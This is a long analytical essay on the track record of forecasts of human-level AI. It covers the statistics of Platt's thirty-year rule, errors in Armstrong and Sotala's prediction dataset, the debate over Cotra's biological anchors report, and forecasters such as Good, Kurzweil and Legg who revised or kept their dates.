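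AI Impacts found weak evidence of a tendency to predict AI about 20 years ahead and little evidence that this tendency is a bias. Reasonable forecasters might also repeat the same horizon as time passes. Muehlhauser was somewhat more worried. His version of the complaint is that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive put it 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path to it and anything later seems overconfident. Judging Grace's chart by eye, he thought the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year while staying 10 to 50 years away. This claim fits the data better than a preference for 15 to 25 years, but it is also much easier to satisfy.

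### The column that didn't identify experts

Armstrong and Sotala wrote that they had marked each prediction as "expert" or "non-expert", but Grace noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for this. The nearest match was "expert authority", one of eight columns recording how a person had arrived at a prediction. The others included "causal model", "outside view" and "philosophical argument".

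Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, gives three reasons to think that somebody mistook this column for a list of experts. No other column could plausibly have been used that way, and Sotala thought this must have been what happened. The column also marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, matching the paper's numbers of "experts" and "non-experts".

"Expert authority" seems to have covered two situations. An expert might have given a date from intuition without further justification, or a non-expert might have relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who backed a date with a model would not get the label. The comparison in the paper was therefore between

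- experts who gave no reasons, together with non-experts who deferred to experts; and
- experts who gave reasons, together with most other non-experts.

Brooks, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Good and Moravec appear in both groups, each with at least one prediction labelled as expert and at least one that is not. Grace notes that this overlap makes the agreement between experts and non-experts less surprising, but these repeated names make up only a little over 10% of the data. She also found AI researchers such as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter among the supposed non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach among the supposed experts. About ten of the 95 entries looked obviously misplaced, and another 30 were doubtful for other reasons.

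The "expert authority" label matches real expertise often enough that the original finding could still be roughly true, but the analysis provides little evidence for it. It shows only that people who cite reasons predict similar dates to people who don't. That may be unsurprising, because whether Kurzweil mentions computer hardware when he makes a prediction doesn't change his date much.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a miscommunication about what his coding meant. He argued that three things still supported the paper's wider conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting dates: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise is hard to develop in this field. The error does not affect the argument from psychology. The failed predictions are less informative than they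 sound, because all fifteen people were wrong about the same event. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction of an earlier date had to fail.

Armstrong replied to Grace with a new breakdown that used AI Impacts' occupational groups. "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities like a person's, and "AI researchers" are everyone else in the field. Grace published his percentages but not the numbers of people behind them. The last column below gives the smallest counts that reproduce all the figures.

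| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| Unlabelled row | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

The reconstructed counts add up to the unlabelled row, so that row almost certainly covers all the groups combined. The group sizes also differ by at most one from those implied by AI Impacts' description, which suggests that the other labels are on the right rows.

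Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He nevertheless thought that every group except "others" had a clear tendency to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead. For AI researchers this is doubtful. On the exponential curve used earlier to judge the 34% share, with a median of 25 years, the expected share between 10 and 25 years is

2^(−10/25) − 2^(−25/25) = 0.76 − 0.50 = 0.26.

The AI researchers' share is 27%, almost exactly what the curve predicts. For all 58 people, the curve predicts about 15 in the band, and 21 or more would occur by chance about one time in twenty. That is far less striking than the original one in 2,400, and Armstrong again chose the band after looking at the data.

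The excess of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead comes from AGI researchers and futurists. AI Impacts found the same division in predictions made since 2000, where the median earliest likely year was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2051 for AI researchers. The year 2051 was 39 to 51 years away for predictions made between 2000 and 2012, well outside that range. So "experts always say twenty years" is a poor description of the AI researchers on this list, although it may fit the AGI researchers.

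Even the difference between AGI researchers and AI researchers in Armstrong's table may be due to chance. With so few people, a gap that large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in nine.

The mix of people also complicates the comparison before and after 2000, because the earlier predictions include no AGI researchers and the later ones include 13. The two distributions could therefore look similar even if predictions changed within occupations. For example, AI researchers may have become more cautious after the failures of the 1960s while a new, more optimistic group entered the dataset. There are too few predictions to check this properly.

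### Why failed predictions can't be compared with all predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions probably have the same errors as old ones, because the 15 failed predictions had similar horizons to the whole list. AI Impacts showed that this inference is backwards.

In its example, people have split evenly for three decades between horizons of 10, 20 and 30 years. Suppose ten people choose each horizon in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, and human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2010.

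| Year of prediction | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed | failed | failed |
| 1990 | failed | failed | still open |
| 2000 | failed | still open | still open |
| 2010 | still open | still open | still open |
| Failed predictions | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| All predictions | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the failed predictions had a horizon of 10 years, compared with a third of all predictions. Predictions with short horizons fail sooner, so they are over-represented among the failures even though forecasters' habits haven't changed.

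The failed predictions would match the whole collection only if the forecasters of 2010 behaved quite differently from their predecessors. Earlier years contributed thirty predictions at each horizon. For the collection to reach the 3:2:1 ratio of the failures, at least sixty people in 2010 would have to say 10 years and thirty would have to say 20, with nobody saying 30. A match between failed and total predictions is therefore evidence that forecasters have changed, whereas Armstrong and Sotala took it as evidence that they hadn't.

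The bias would disappear if the old predictions were old enough. If everyone in the example had made their predictions either a century ago or this year, all the old predictions would have failed, even those for 30 years ahead, so the failures would be a fair sample of the predictions from that time. In the real list, the typical horizon and time between predictions are both about twenty years, so the bias is serious.

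AI Impacts points out that a direct comparison of predictions made before and after 2000 found similar horizons. This is some evidence that forecasters have kept the same habits. The match, correctly interpreted, might seem to favor recent forecasters by suggesting that they differ from the people who were wrong. But the direct comparison is more useful because it doesn't select predictions by whether they failed.

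### Three circles of forecasters

In 2016 Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by who had made them. Muehlhauser found that 46 of them, or 71%, came from three circles:

- five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971;
- 18 came from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s;
- 23 came from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

He gives the remainder as 29, which must be a slip for 19 if the total is 65.

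The futurists discussed the technological singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or corresponded regularly with people who did. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

How the list was compiled explains some of this. MIRI, which commissioned the original search, had created the website LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had been an active member of Extropy Chat. The searchers found many predictions in their own circles, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with different contacts, in machine learning for example, might have found a fairly different set. He found several suitable predictions in his own reading that were not on the list.

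The 23 interviews are a particular problem for studying fixed-horizon clustering because Kruel asked people roughly the same questions within about two years, much like a survey. The interviews record what those people thought in 2011 and 2012, so they can't show whether forecasters keep the same horizon as the decades pass. Without them, 42 predictions cover more than half a century, and 18 of those come from people who were talking to each other.

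The futurists may have reached similar dates because they exchanged good arguments about computer hardware. But if one persuasive estimate spread through a mailing list, the cluster is evidence about that estimate and its influence, and counting it as 18 separate opinions exaggerates the evidence for a general human habit. Muehlhauser took the lack of diversity as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any pattern in the list.

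### The quotations from Simon and Minsky

Discussions of failed AI predictions often rely on a few sentences from the 1960s and from 1970. Muehlhauser looked up the originals and concluded that some early AI scientists did expect something like human-level AI within a couple of decades, but that people commonly exaggerate what the most famous quotations show.

Muehlhauser's doubt about Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction is based on the jobs that Simon expected people to keep. Simon wrote that machines would "technologically" be capable of any work, but that people would "economically" keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage over machines.

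The doubt is reasonable, but the passage is ambiguous. Comparative advantage can leave people with work even if machines are better at everything, because it may be most profitable to use the machines where their lead over people is largest. Simon could have meant that machines would be able to do every job but would be too costly, or too valuable elsewhere, to do all of them. On that reading, his prediction was as bold as it is reputed to be. His other statements make this reading more plausible. In a 1957 talk, he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future".

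The most extreme quotation comes from Brad Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* magazine. According to Darrach, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told him that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and later called the quotation "made up".

There are other reasons to doubt the article. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, although it could barely manage a straight corridor, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald". The Minsky quotation may still be accurate, but it is a poor data point.

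Minsky's undisputed statements were optimistic too, but much vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. An analyst who converts "within a generation" into a number of years will probably choose 20, 25 or 30. A list of many such phrases would show clusters at round distances even if the speakers had no particular number in mind.

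Minsky later recalled that in those days he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this before 1981, so the recollection may reflect hindsight. The earliest version he found from McCarthy, from 1977, gives a range of five to 500 years. McCarthy's point was that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs", but the midpoint rule would turn his range into a prediction for 2229.

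Darrach's article was on the original list, and Grace names him as one of the people wrongly treated as experts. If the article is also one of the six pre-1980 predictions in AI Impacts' version, removing it would leave five, all still below the 30-year median. The probability of all five falling below the median by chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%, twice the probability for six. One unreliable magazine quotation could therefore account for half the apparent strength of the evidence that early forecasters were unusually optimistic.

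## Platt's thirty-year rule and the biological anchors report

Platt's law is the half-joking rule, named after Charles Platt, that forecasts of strong AI always put it about thirty years away. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast that also came out about thirty years ahead, and people have argued ever since about whether the match was more than a coincidence. Cotra explained every step of her forecast, whereas old lists of predictions rarely record how people arrived at their dates.

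### Platt's remark and Vinge's thirty years

The rule goes back to a remark by Platt that Vinge mentioned in his 1993 talk, citing only a private communication. In Vinge's words, Platt's point was that AI enthusiasts had been "making claims like this for the last thirty years". The thirty years in this quotation are how long people had been making the claims. The remark involves a thirty-year horizon only because "like this" refers to Vinge's own belief that greater-than-human intelligence would come within thirty years. The universal version, that "any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years out", comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021).

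Yudkowsky suspects that the thirty years in Vinge's abstract was a deliberate reference to Platt, and thinks that Vinge's bounds of 2005 and 2030 should count as the real forecast. Elsewhere in the talk, Vinge wishes he could view these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty, so an analyst could also take twenty years as his horizon. Since Vinge knew about the pattern, he is a poor example of someone following it unknowingly.

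Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* is just as hard to interpret. Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky gives 2010 as Moravec's date for strong AI, a horizon of 22 years.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's piece thought this was unfair. Paul Christiano quoted Moravec as expecting the necessary computer to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and took the forecast to fall somewhere between those years. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, skimmed the book and found predictions of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years, and of machines that surpass people in every important way within 50. Moravec doesn't give a figure of thirty years in any of these passages,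 but the midpoint of Christiano's range is 32 years, which could be counted as a case of Platt's law.

### How Cotra got to 2050

Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained that she calculated when somebody could afford the computation to train such a model, and used that date as a proxy for when it would arrive. She thought it might arrive earlier or later than the proxy date, but the proxy gave her something concrete to estimate.

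Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra made six estimates based on biology, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the estimates in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten.

| What Cotra compared training to | FLOP required | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
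| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights in Alexander's summary add up to 90%. They are judgments about plausibility, and so are several of the other inputs:

- how much computation the brain does, where the plausible range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and how much less efficient than a brain an AI would be (Cotra chose ten times);
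- how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation required (by half every two to three years);
- how quickly computation gets cheaper (by half every 2.5 years);
- how much a developer would spend on one training run ($1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years, up to 1% of national GDP);
- how fast the economy grows (3% a year).

The biological anchors report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra later gave the median as about 2050.

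The table uses the 10³³ FLOP estimate alone to show how the date changes with the rate of algorithmic progress. It compares a rate from the middle of Cotra's range with a much faster one. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training would have cost $10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion dollars. In both cases, computation gets cheaper at Cotra's rate, and her assumed training budget grows from $1 billion in 2025.

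| Year | Budget | Cost if algorithms halve it every 2.5 years | Cost if algorithms cut it to a third every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $625 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 2030 | $6 billion | $39 trillion | $11 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $2.4 trillion | $11 million |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $153 billion | $11,000 |

The training becomes affordable just before 2040 at the slower rate and during 2030 at the faster rate. These round figures leave out the uncertainty in each input and give earlier dates than Cotra's full model, so the gap of about nine years matters more than either date.

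Mistakes about the amount of computation affect the date much less. At the slower rate, the gap between cost and budget shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 every year, so if training takes ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, the date moves back by only about two and a half years.

Alexander was nervous that Cotra's estimates of the computation required differ by up to seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of the six produce dates within twenty years of 2050. In the simplified calculation, estimates from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ FLOP produce dates only about 15 years apart. The dates agree because they all rely on the same growth rates, so their agreement isn't much independent support for 2050.

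Alexander also ran the full model with his own inputs. He changed the weights, made algorithms improve faster and computation get cheaper more slowly, and lowered both economic growth and the most that anyone would spend. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he considered a small change, but some of his changes partly cancel others out because they push the date in opposite directions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares Cotra's own alternative settings, which gave a median of 2040 on aggressive assumptions and 2090 on conservative ones. Settings that she considered worth reporting could therefore put transformative AI anywhere from 20 to 70 years away.

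### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky attacked the report in December 2021, in a dialogue whose characters include himself, Moravec, and an invented spokesman for Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. He said only the first could be extrapolated from a graph. He also pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts.

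If biology doesn't determine the date, something else must. When the spokesman mentions the allowance for better algorithms, Yudkowsky replies that he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model hit the "psychologically overdetermined" figure of thirty years so exactly.

This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a researcher in 2020 enters first guesses and gets 2027. Most readers would find that date absurd, so the researcher rechecks the inputs and finds that some were too optimistic. If the result is 2110, the researcher looks for inputs that were too pessimistic. If it is 2050, nothing seems to need checking. Each correction may be sensible, but the researcher stops correcting once the date sounds reasonable, which by Platt's law means thirty years away.

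Alexander invented an example that shows how little adjustment this can take. A Victorian scientist decides that spaceships will arrive when ships are as big as the Moon. The largest ship in 1858 is about 200 meters long, and Alexander's deliberately rough figure for the Moon is 350 kilometers, so ships must double in length nearly eleven times. They have been doubling every 15 years, which would put spaceships at about 2020. But the latest ship may be an outlier, so the scientist rounds 15 up to 18 and gets 2052, the same year as Cotra's estimate.

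The example shows that a modeler could do this, but not that Cotra did. Yudkowsky's spokesman offers the defense that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. If so, the method produces a fixed date. It would have given a horizon of 60 years in 1990 and 30 in 2020, and it would match Platt's law only because of when Cotra happened to do the work.

Yudkowsky was unconvinced, because someone looking back can choose the trends that turned out to continue. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, writes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that people in 1990 didn't have enough information for an estimate like Cotra's to make much sense. If he is right, the method can't have a track record from 1990, which is another reason to doubt this defense.

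### Do past forecasts follow the rule?

Karnofsky first replied that Yudkowsky had exaggerated both the precision of Platt's law and how well it matched the report. The evidence about the law's precision came from the AI Impacts predictions. Matthew Barnett, another reader of the dialogue, had drawn a line across them at thirty years and found the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the standards of a half-joke. Another reader thought the predictions made since 1994 had a median horizon of about 35 years. Karnofsky looked at the same chart and expected a fitted trend to differ substantially from Barnett's line and to give a horizon of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020.

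Barnett then fitted a trend line. Alexander reports that he agreed with Karnofsky that the result did not look great for the law. Barnett also removed every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary, to keep a few extreme dates from dominating the result. The new trend was closer to the law, and the median horizon was 25 years.

The cutoff favors Platt's law, though. A prediction made in 1960 could be up to 140 years ahead and still be included, while one made in 2010 could be only 90 years ahead. If horizons did lengthen over time, removing dates after 2100 would hide some of the increase. Applying the same limit to every prediction, such as 90 years, would have been a fairer test.

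The other difficulty is how close to thirty years a prediction must be to count as a match. Supporters have accepted medians of 25 and 35 years as close enough, and the individual predictions vary far more than those medians do. About one in eight predictions on the original MIRI list was for a date more than 75 years away. The data are compatible with a typical forecast of a few decades, but the rule is plainly false as a statement about "any AI forecast".

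Karnofsky also pointed out that the report's readers had not converged on thirty years. His own median was 40 years, and he knew several people who had read the same analysis and arrived at medians of 15 years or less. One user of Cotra's spreadsheet later recalled changing each input to a more believable value and getting a median of around 2030. People can therefore use the model without arriving at thirty years, but these examples do little to answer the rest of Yudkowsky's complaint, that the inputs are loose enough for people to get the answer they already find plausible.

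Karnofsky thought a softer objection would have been fair, that it is suspicious for the report to predict the same "few decades" as so many earlier forecasts. He answered that "a few decades" had been a good forecast for the last few decades. Whether it was depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. If "a few decades" means 20 to 40 years, an arrival in 2035 would make the forecast correct for anyone who gave it between 1995 and 2015. An arrival in about 2060, Karnofsky's own median, would make it correct only from 2020 onward, and Moravec's predicted date of 2010 would be fifty years too early. Karnofsky still found Moravec impressive compared with the common intuition that AI was nowhere close and could be ignored.

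A forecaster who always says "thirty years" will be right once, thirty years before the event. So even if the forecasts of the 1990s and 2000s prove accurate, some of the people who made them may have been repeating a habit and been lucky in their timing. Karnofsky argues only that the report's resemblance to earlier forecasts does not count against it, and he says explicitly that this is not an argument that the report is correct.

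His main defense was that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the number. He argued that by the time somebody can afford to build transformative AI by Cotra's route, somebody may well have built it by that route or a cheaper one, which makes 2050 a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky doubted that the route would work at all, and if it doesn't, 2050 is not an upper limit.

Cotra treated the result as a rough central estimate. She thought the reasons the model's dates might be too late roughly balanced the reasons they might be too early. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, she admits to reaching this judgment by "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". If a sense of what sounds reasonable influenced the median, this judgment is a likely place for it to have done so.

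### How much the argument depends on the rule

Kokotajlo thought the dispute depended heavily on whether Platt's law was true. As he understood Yudkowsky, the model had enough free inputs to predict a wide range of dates, and the choice of 30 years came from implicit biases. If forecasters typically predicted 10 years or 60, there would be less reason to attribute a result of 30 to bias.

Adam Shimi, who had written a long interpretation of Yudkowsky's ideas about knowledge, strongly disagreed. He thought Platt's law was the least important topic in the piece and that every real argument would hold without it. He noted that "Platt" appears six times in about 20,000 words. Yudkowsky also has the spokesman rebuke him for the remark about tunable parameters, which Shimi took as a sign that the remark was a quip. Yudkowsky generally demands a model of how things work, so an argument from surface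 resemblance would be out of character.

Shimi seems right about the main argument. If comparisons with the brain can't tell us when human-level AI will arrive, it doesn't matter whether they produce 2030, 2050 or 2150. But this argument shows only that the date is unreliable. Explaining why Cotra got 2050 in particular requires something like Platt's law, and Kokotajlo was right that it then matters whether the law is true.

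### What happened to the forecast after 2020

Yudkowsky predicted that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biological estimate showing AI thirty years away. So far, later estimates based on Cotra's have not kept AI thirty years away.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her median had been 2050, so it moved ten years earlier, and her horizon fell from 30 years to 18. Under Platt's law, her median would have moved to 2052. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median of 2043, or 20 years ahead. In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model and got 2030.

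Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then, most people in the debate expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and he no longer found Cotra's original median plausible. Using Crox's comparison with data from the research group Epoch AI, he traced most of the error to one input. Cotra and Davidson had expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They had forecast spending and prices fairly well, but they had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch's figure was 200%. That difference accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

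The biological comparisons attracted most of the ridicule but mattered little to the result. Alexander says that dropping all but the most plausible one barely changes it. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete, and Alexander didn't think one had appeared by 2026. But Yudkowsky was apparently right that 2050 was too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two inputs, and singled out algorithmic progress, which Cotra acknowledged in the report she had barely researched.

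Crox's revision clearly followed evidence, since he replaced guesses with measurements. It is harder to judge whether Cotra's did. The summary of her update lists surprisingly fast progress among the main reasons, along with the possibility of training AI on short tasks and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. The lower bar brings the date forward regardless of how fast AI is improving. Cotra also mentions that very short timelines had become much more common around her in those two years.

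A reader of Astral Codex Ten used this to make the charge again in a different form. The reader suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the forecast date, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date reasonable. The reader quoted her description of the 2022 changes as mostly "updates made from thinking about things more and talking about them with people", rather than from events. There was no obvious reason for such changes to go in the same direction as the mood around her, yet they did. The reader acknowledged, however, that she made them before the release of ChatGPT, which was when the mood changed most.

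This version of the criticism is much harder to test than Platt's law. It allows the reasonable-sounding number to change, so a horizon of 18 years in 2022 fits it as well as one of 30 years in 2020. Forecasters can also find a mistake by thinking more, in which case it is reasonable for them to update without new events.

Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust the crucial input, because there was only one suitable study of algorithmic progress. The reader objected that she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 by other means, since her 2022 update made about five changes that brought the date closer, and none of them simply increased that input.

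Cotra had some discretion even in estimating algorithmic progress. The study, by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition task halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years because she expected slower progress on a broader and less well-defined task. In the simplified calculation above, training becomes affordable by about 2036 with the study's figure, 2040 with Cotra's, and 2030 with the later measurement. Her adjustment therefore accounts for roughly four of the nine years of error, and the study for the other five. She had explained the adjustment and warned that some readers would prefer to adjust in the opposite direction.

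## Forecasters and platforms that gave more than one date

Cotra's update shows how one person's date moved, and we can check the same thing for anyone who has given at least two dates. We can't do this with a list that has only one date per person, because differences between forecasters can look like a change of mind or hide one.

Turnover among forecasters can keep the average horizon fixed even when each forecaster's own horizon shrinks. Suppose one new forecaster joins the debate every year, predicts human-level AI in 30 years, and repeats that date every year until it arrives. A researcher who records each person once, when they join, will find a horizon of 30 years in every decade. A researcher who surveys everyone active in a given year will find horizons from 1 to 30 years, averaging about 15, in every decade. Both could report that human-level AI always stays the same distance away,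 although no forecaster postponed a date.

For a source with two or more forecasts, we can calculate the drift, the number of years the predicted date moves per calendar year. A forecaster who keeps the same date has a drift of 0, and one who keeps the same horizon has a drift of 1. A drift above 1 means the horizon is getting longer. Cotra's drift was about −5, since her predicted date moved ten years earlier in two years.

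### I. J. Good, 1959 to 1970

Good gave four forecasts in eleven years, all of which Muehlhauser quotes.

| Year | What Good forecast | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 | 20 years |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More likely than not by 2000 | At most 35 years |
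| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 years |

Good's three forecasts with a central date all fall in the band of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala tested. Between 1959 and 1970 his predicted date moved 15 years later, a drift of about 1.4 years per calendar year. It moved one year earlier between 1959 and 1962, as if Good were holding to the late 1970s, and then 16 years later over the next eight years.

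If Good had always predicted "twenty years", he would have given 1982 in his 1962 forecast and 1990 in his 1970 one. His actual dates were four years earlier and four years later, respectively, which are small differences compared with the margins he gave. A fixed horizon describes his forecasts better than a fixed date, because his 1970 forecast was 15 years later than his first date, 1979.

Good may have been responding to events rather than repeating a number. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would do so soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do. Somebody who followed these events might well have moved their date for human-level AI back by 15 years. Good's 1970 date is also five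 years later than the end of his 1959 range, so the change was larger than his own margin of error.

The dates also understate how much his optimism grew between 1959 and 1962, because he changed what he was predicting. In 1959 his date was for a useful artificial brain, and he expected an "explosion" only once a machine was good enough to design a better one. By 1962 his date covered the explosion too. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. His 1962 date was a year earlier than his 1959 date, though it was for a harder achievement, and he had raised his cost estimate from $100 million to about $500 million.

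Other early optimists left no such series. According to Hans Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 McCarthy's estimate was five to 500 years. Muehlhauser's impression is that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. A collection of repeat forecasts will tend to miss people who responded to failure by no longer giving usable dates.

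### Dates that Kurzweil and Legg kept

Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted that human-level AI will arrive in 2029. His horizon shrank from 30 years in 1999 to about three in 2026, and his drift is 0 because the predicted date has not changed.

Shane Legg of DeepMind did something similar and wrote about it every year. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, reported that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI for 2025. He also expected sceptics to deny that it had happened. When he tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically that year, the most likely year was still 2025, but the mean was 2028, and he put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. He explained that the later mean came from the probability he now assigned to the 2030s, not from greater pessimism.

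At the end of 2011 Legg left these numbers unchanged. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, quotes that forecast as the last in the yearly series. It describes a log-normal curve with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025. We can work out the median from these two figures if we assume that the curve starts at the beginning of 2012. The mean is then 16 years away and the mode 13, and for a log-normal curve

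σ² = ln(16/13)/1.5 = 0.14, and median = 16 × e^(−σ²/2) = 14.9 years.

That puts Legg's median at about 2027. The same calculation from the beginning of 2010 also gives about 2027, so his horizon shrank by two years in the two years between the forecasts.

A forecaster who keeps the same date might have worked it out from something solid, or might be anchored to it. Legg's unchanged date from 2009 to 2011 can't show which, because he gave almost no probability to arrival before 2012, so the absence of human-level AI in those years gave him no reason to change it. Keeping a date becomes harder to justify as time passes. About half the probability in Legg's curve fell before October 2026. If human-level AI had not arrived by then, that alone would have moved the median to about 2031, and a forecaster who still named 2027 would need to point to encouraging evidence.

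Legg gave reasons that others could examine. He projected that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, and concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He was encouraged that the brain appeared to use a kind of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that engineers already understood. He called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack" and expected little help with it from neuroscientists for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill the cortex's role within the next ten years.

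These reasons can't be the source of the date, because Legg had settled on 2025 by about 1999. He described 2009 as the year he learned far more neuroscience than ever before, yet after a decade of new information his most likely year was still 2025. Evidence for earlier and later dates may have balanced out. But anchoring could have had the same effect, since a forecaster who reviews an old date every December starts from that date each time.

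In the comments on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman objected that the range was too narrow. He thought most people with comparable knowledge would not have made similar predictions, so Legg needed a good explanation for their disagreement before putting 90% on an 18-year window. Legg answered that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the prospects for general AI, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted this was quite likely selection bias. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and the mind, who disagreed very strongly. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, noted that his own October 2008 estimate matched Legg's to the year.

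A forecaster who keeps the same date is not postponing human-level AI every time it fails to appear, but this tells us little about how they chose the date. Kurzweil's 2029 was exactly thirty years away when he adopted it in 1999. His forecast would therefore fit Platt's law in a list that recorded him only that year, but would contradict it in one that followed him for the next quarter of a century.

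Legg's 2011 forecast also included a prediction that is more useful for judging his reasoning. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt rather than programmed in. An interim prediction like this gives the forecaster an occasion to revise the main date long before it arrives.

### The same researchers, asked twice

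Unlike Kurzweil, Legg and Good, the people surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) were ordinary AI researchers. They were asked the question twice, which as far as the team knew had not been done before with such a group. In 2019 the team wrote to all 352 people who had answered a survey by Grace and others in May and June 2016. They got 84 replies and, after exclusions, could match 49 people's new forecasts to their 2016 ones.

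The question both times was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Others gave the number of years until it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Each of the 49 got the same version in both years, which matters because the version strongly affects the answers. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three numbers and combined the curves into one for the group.

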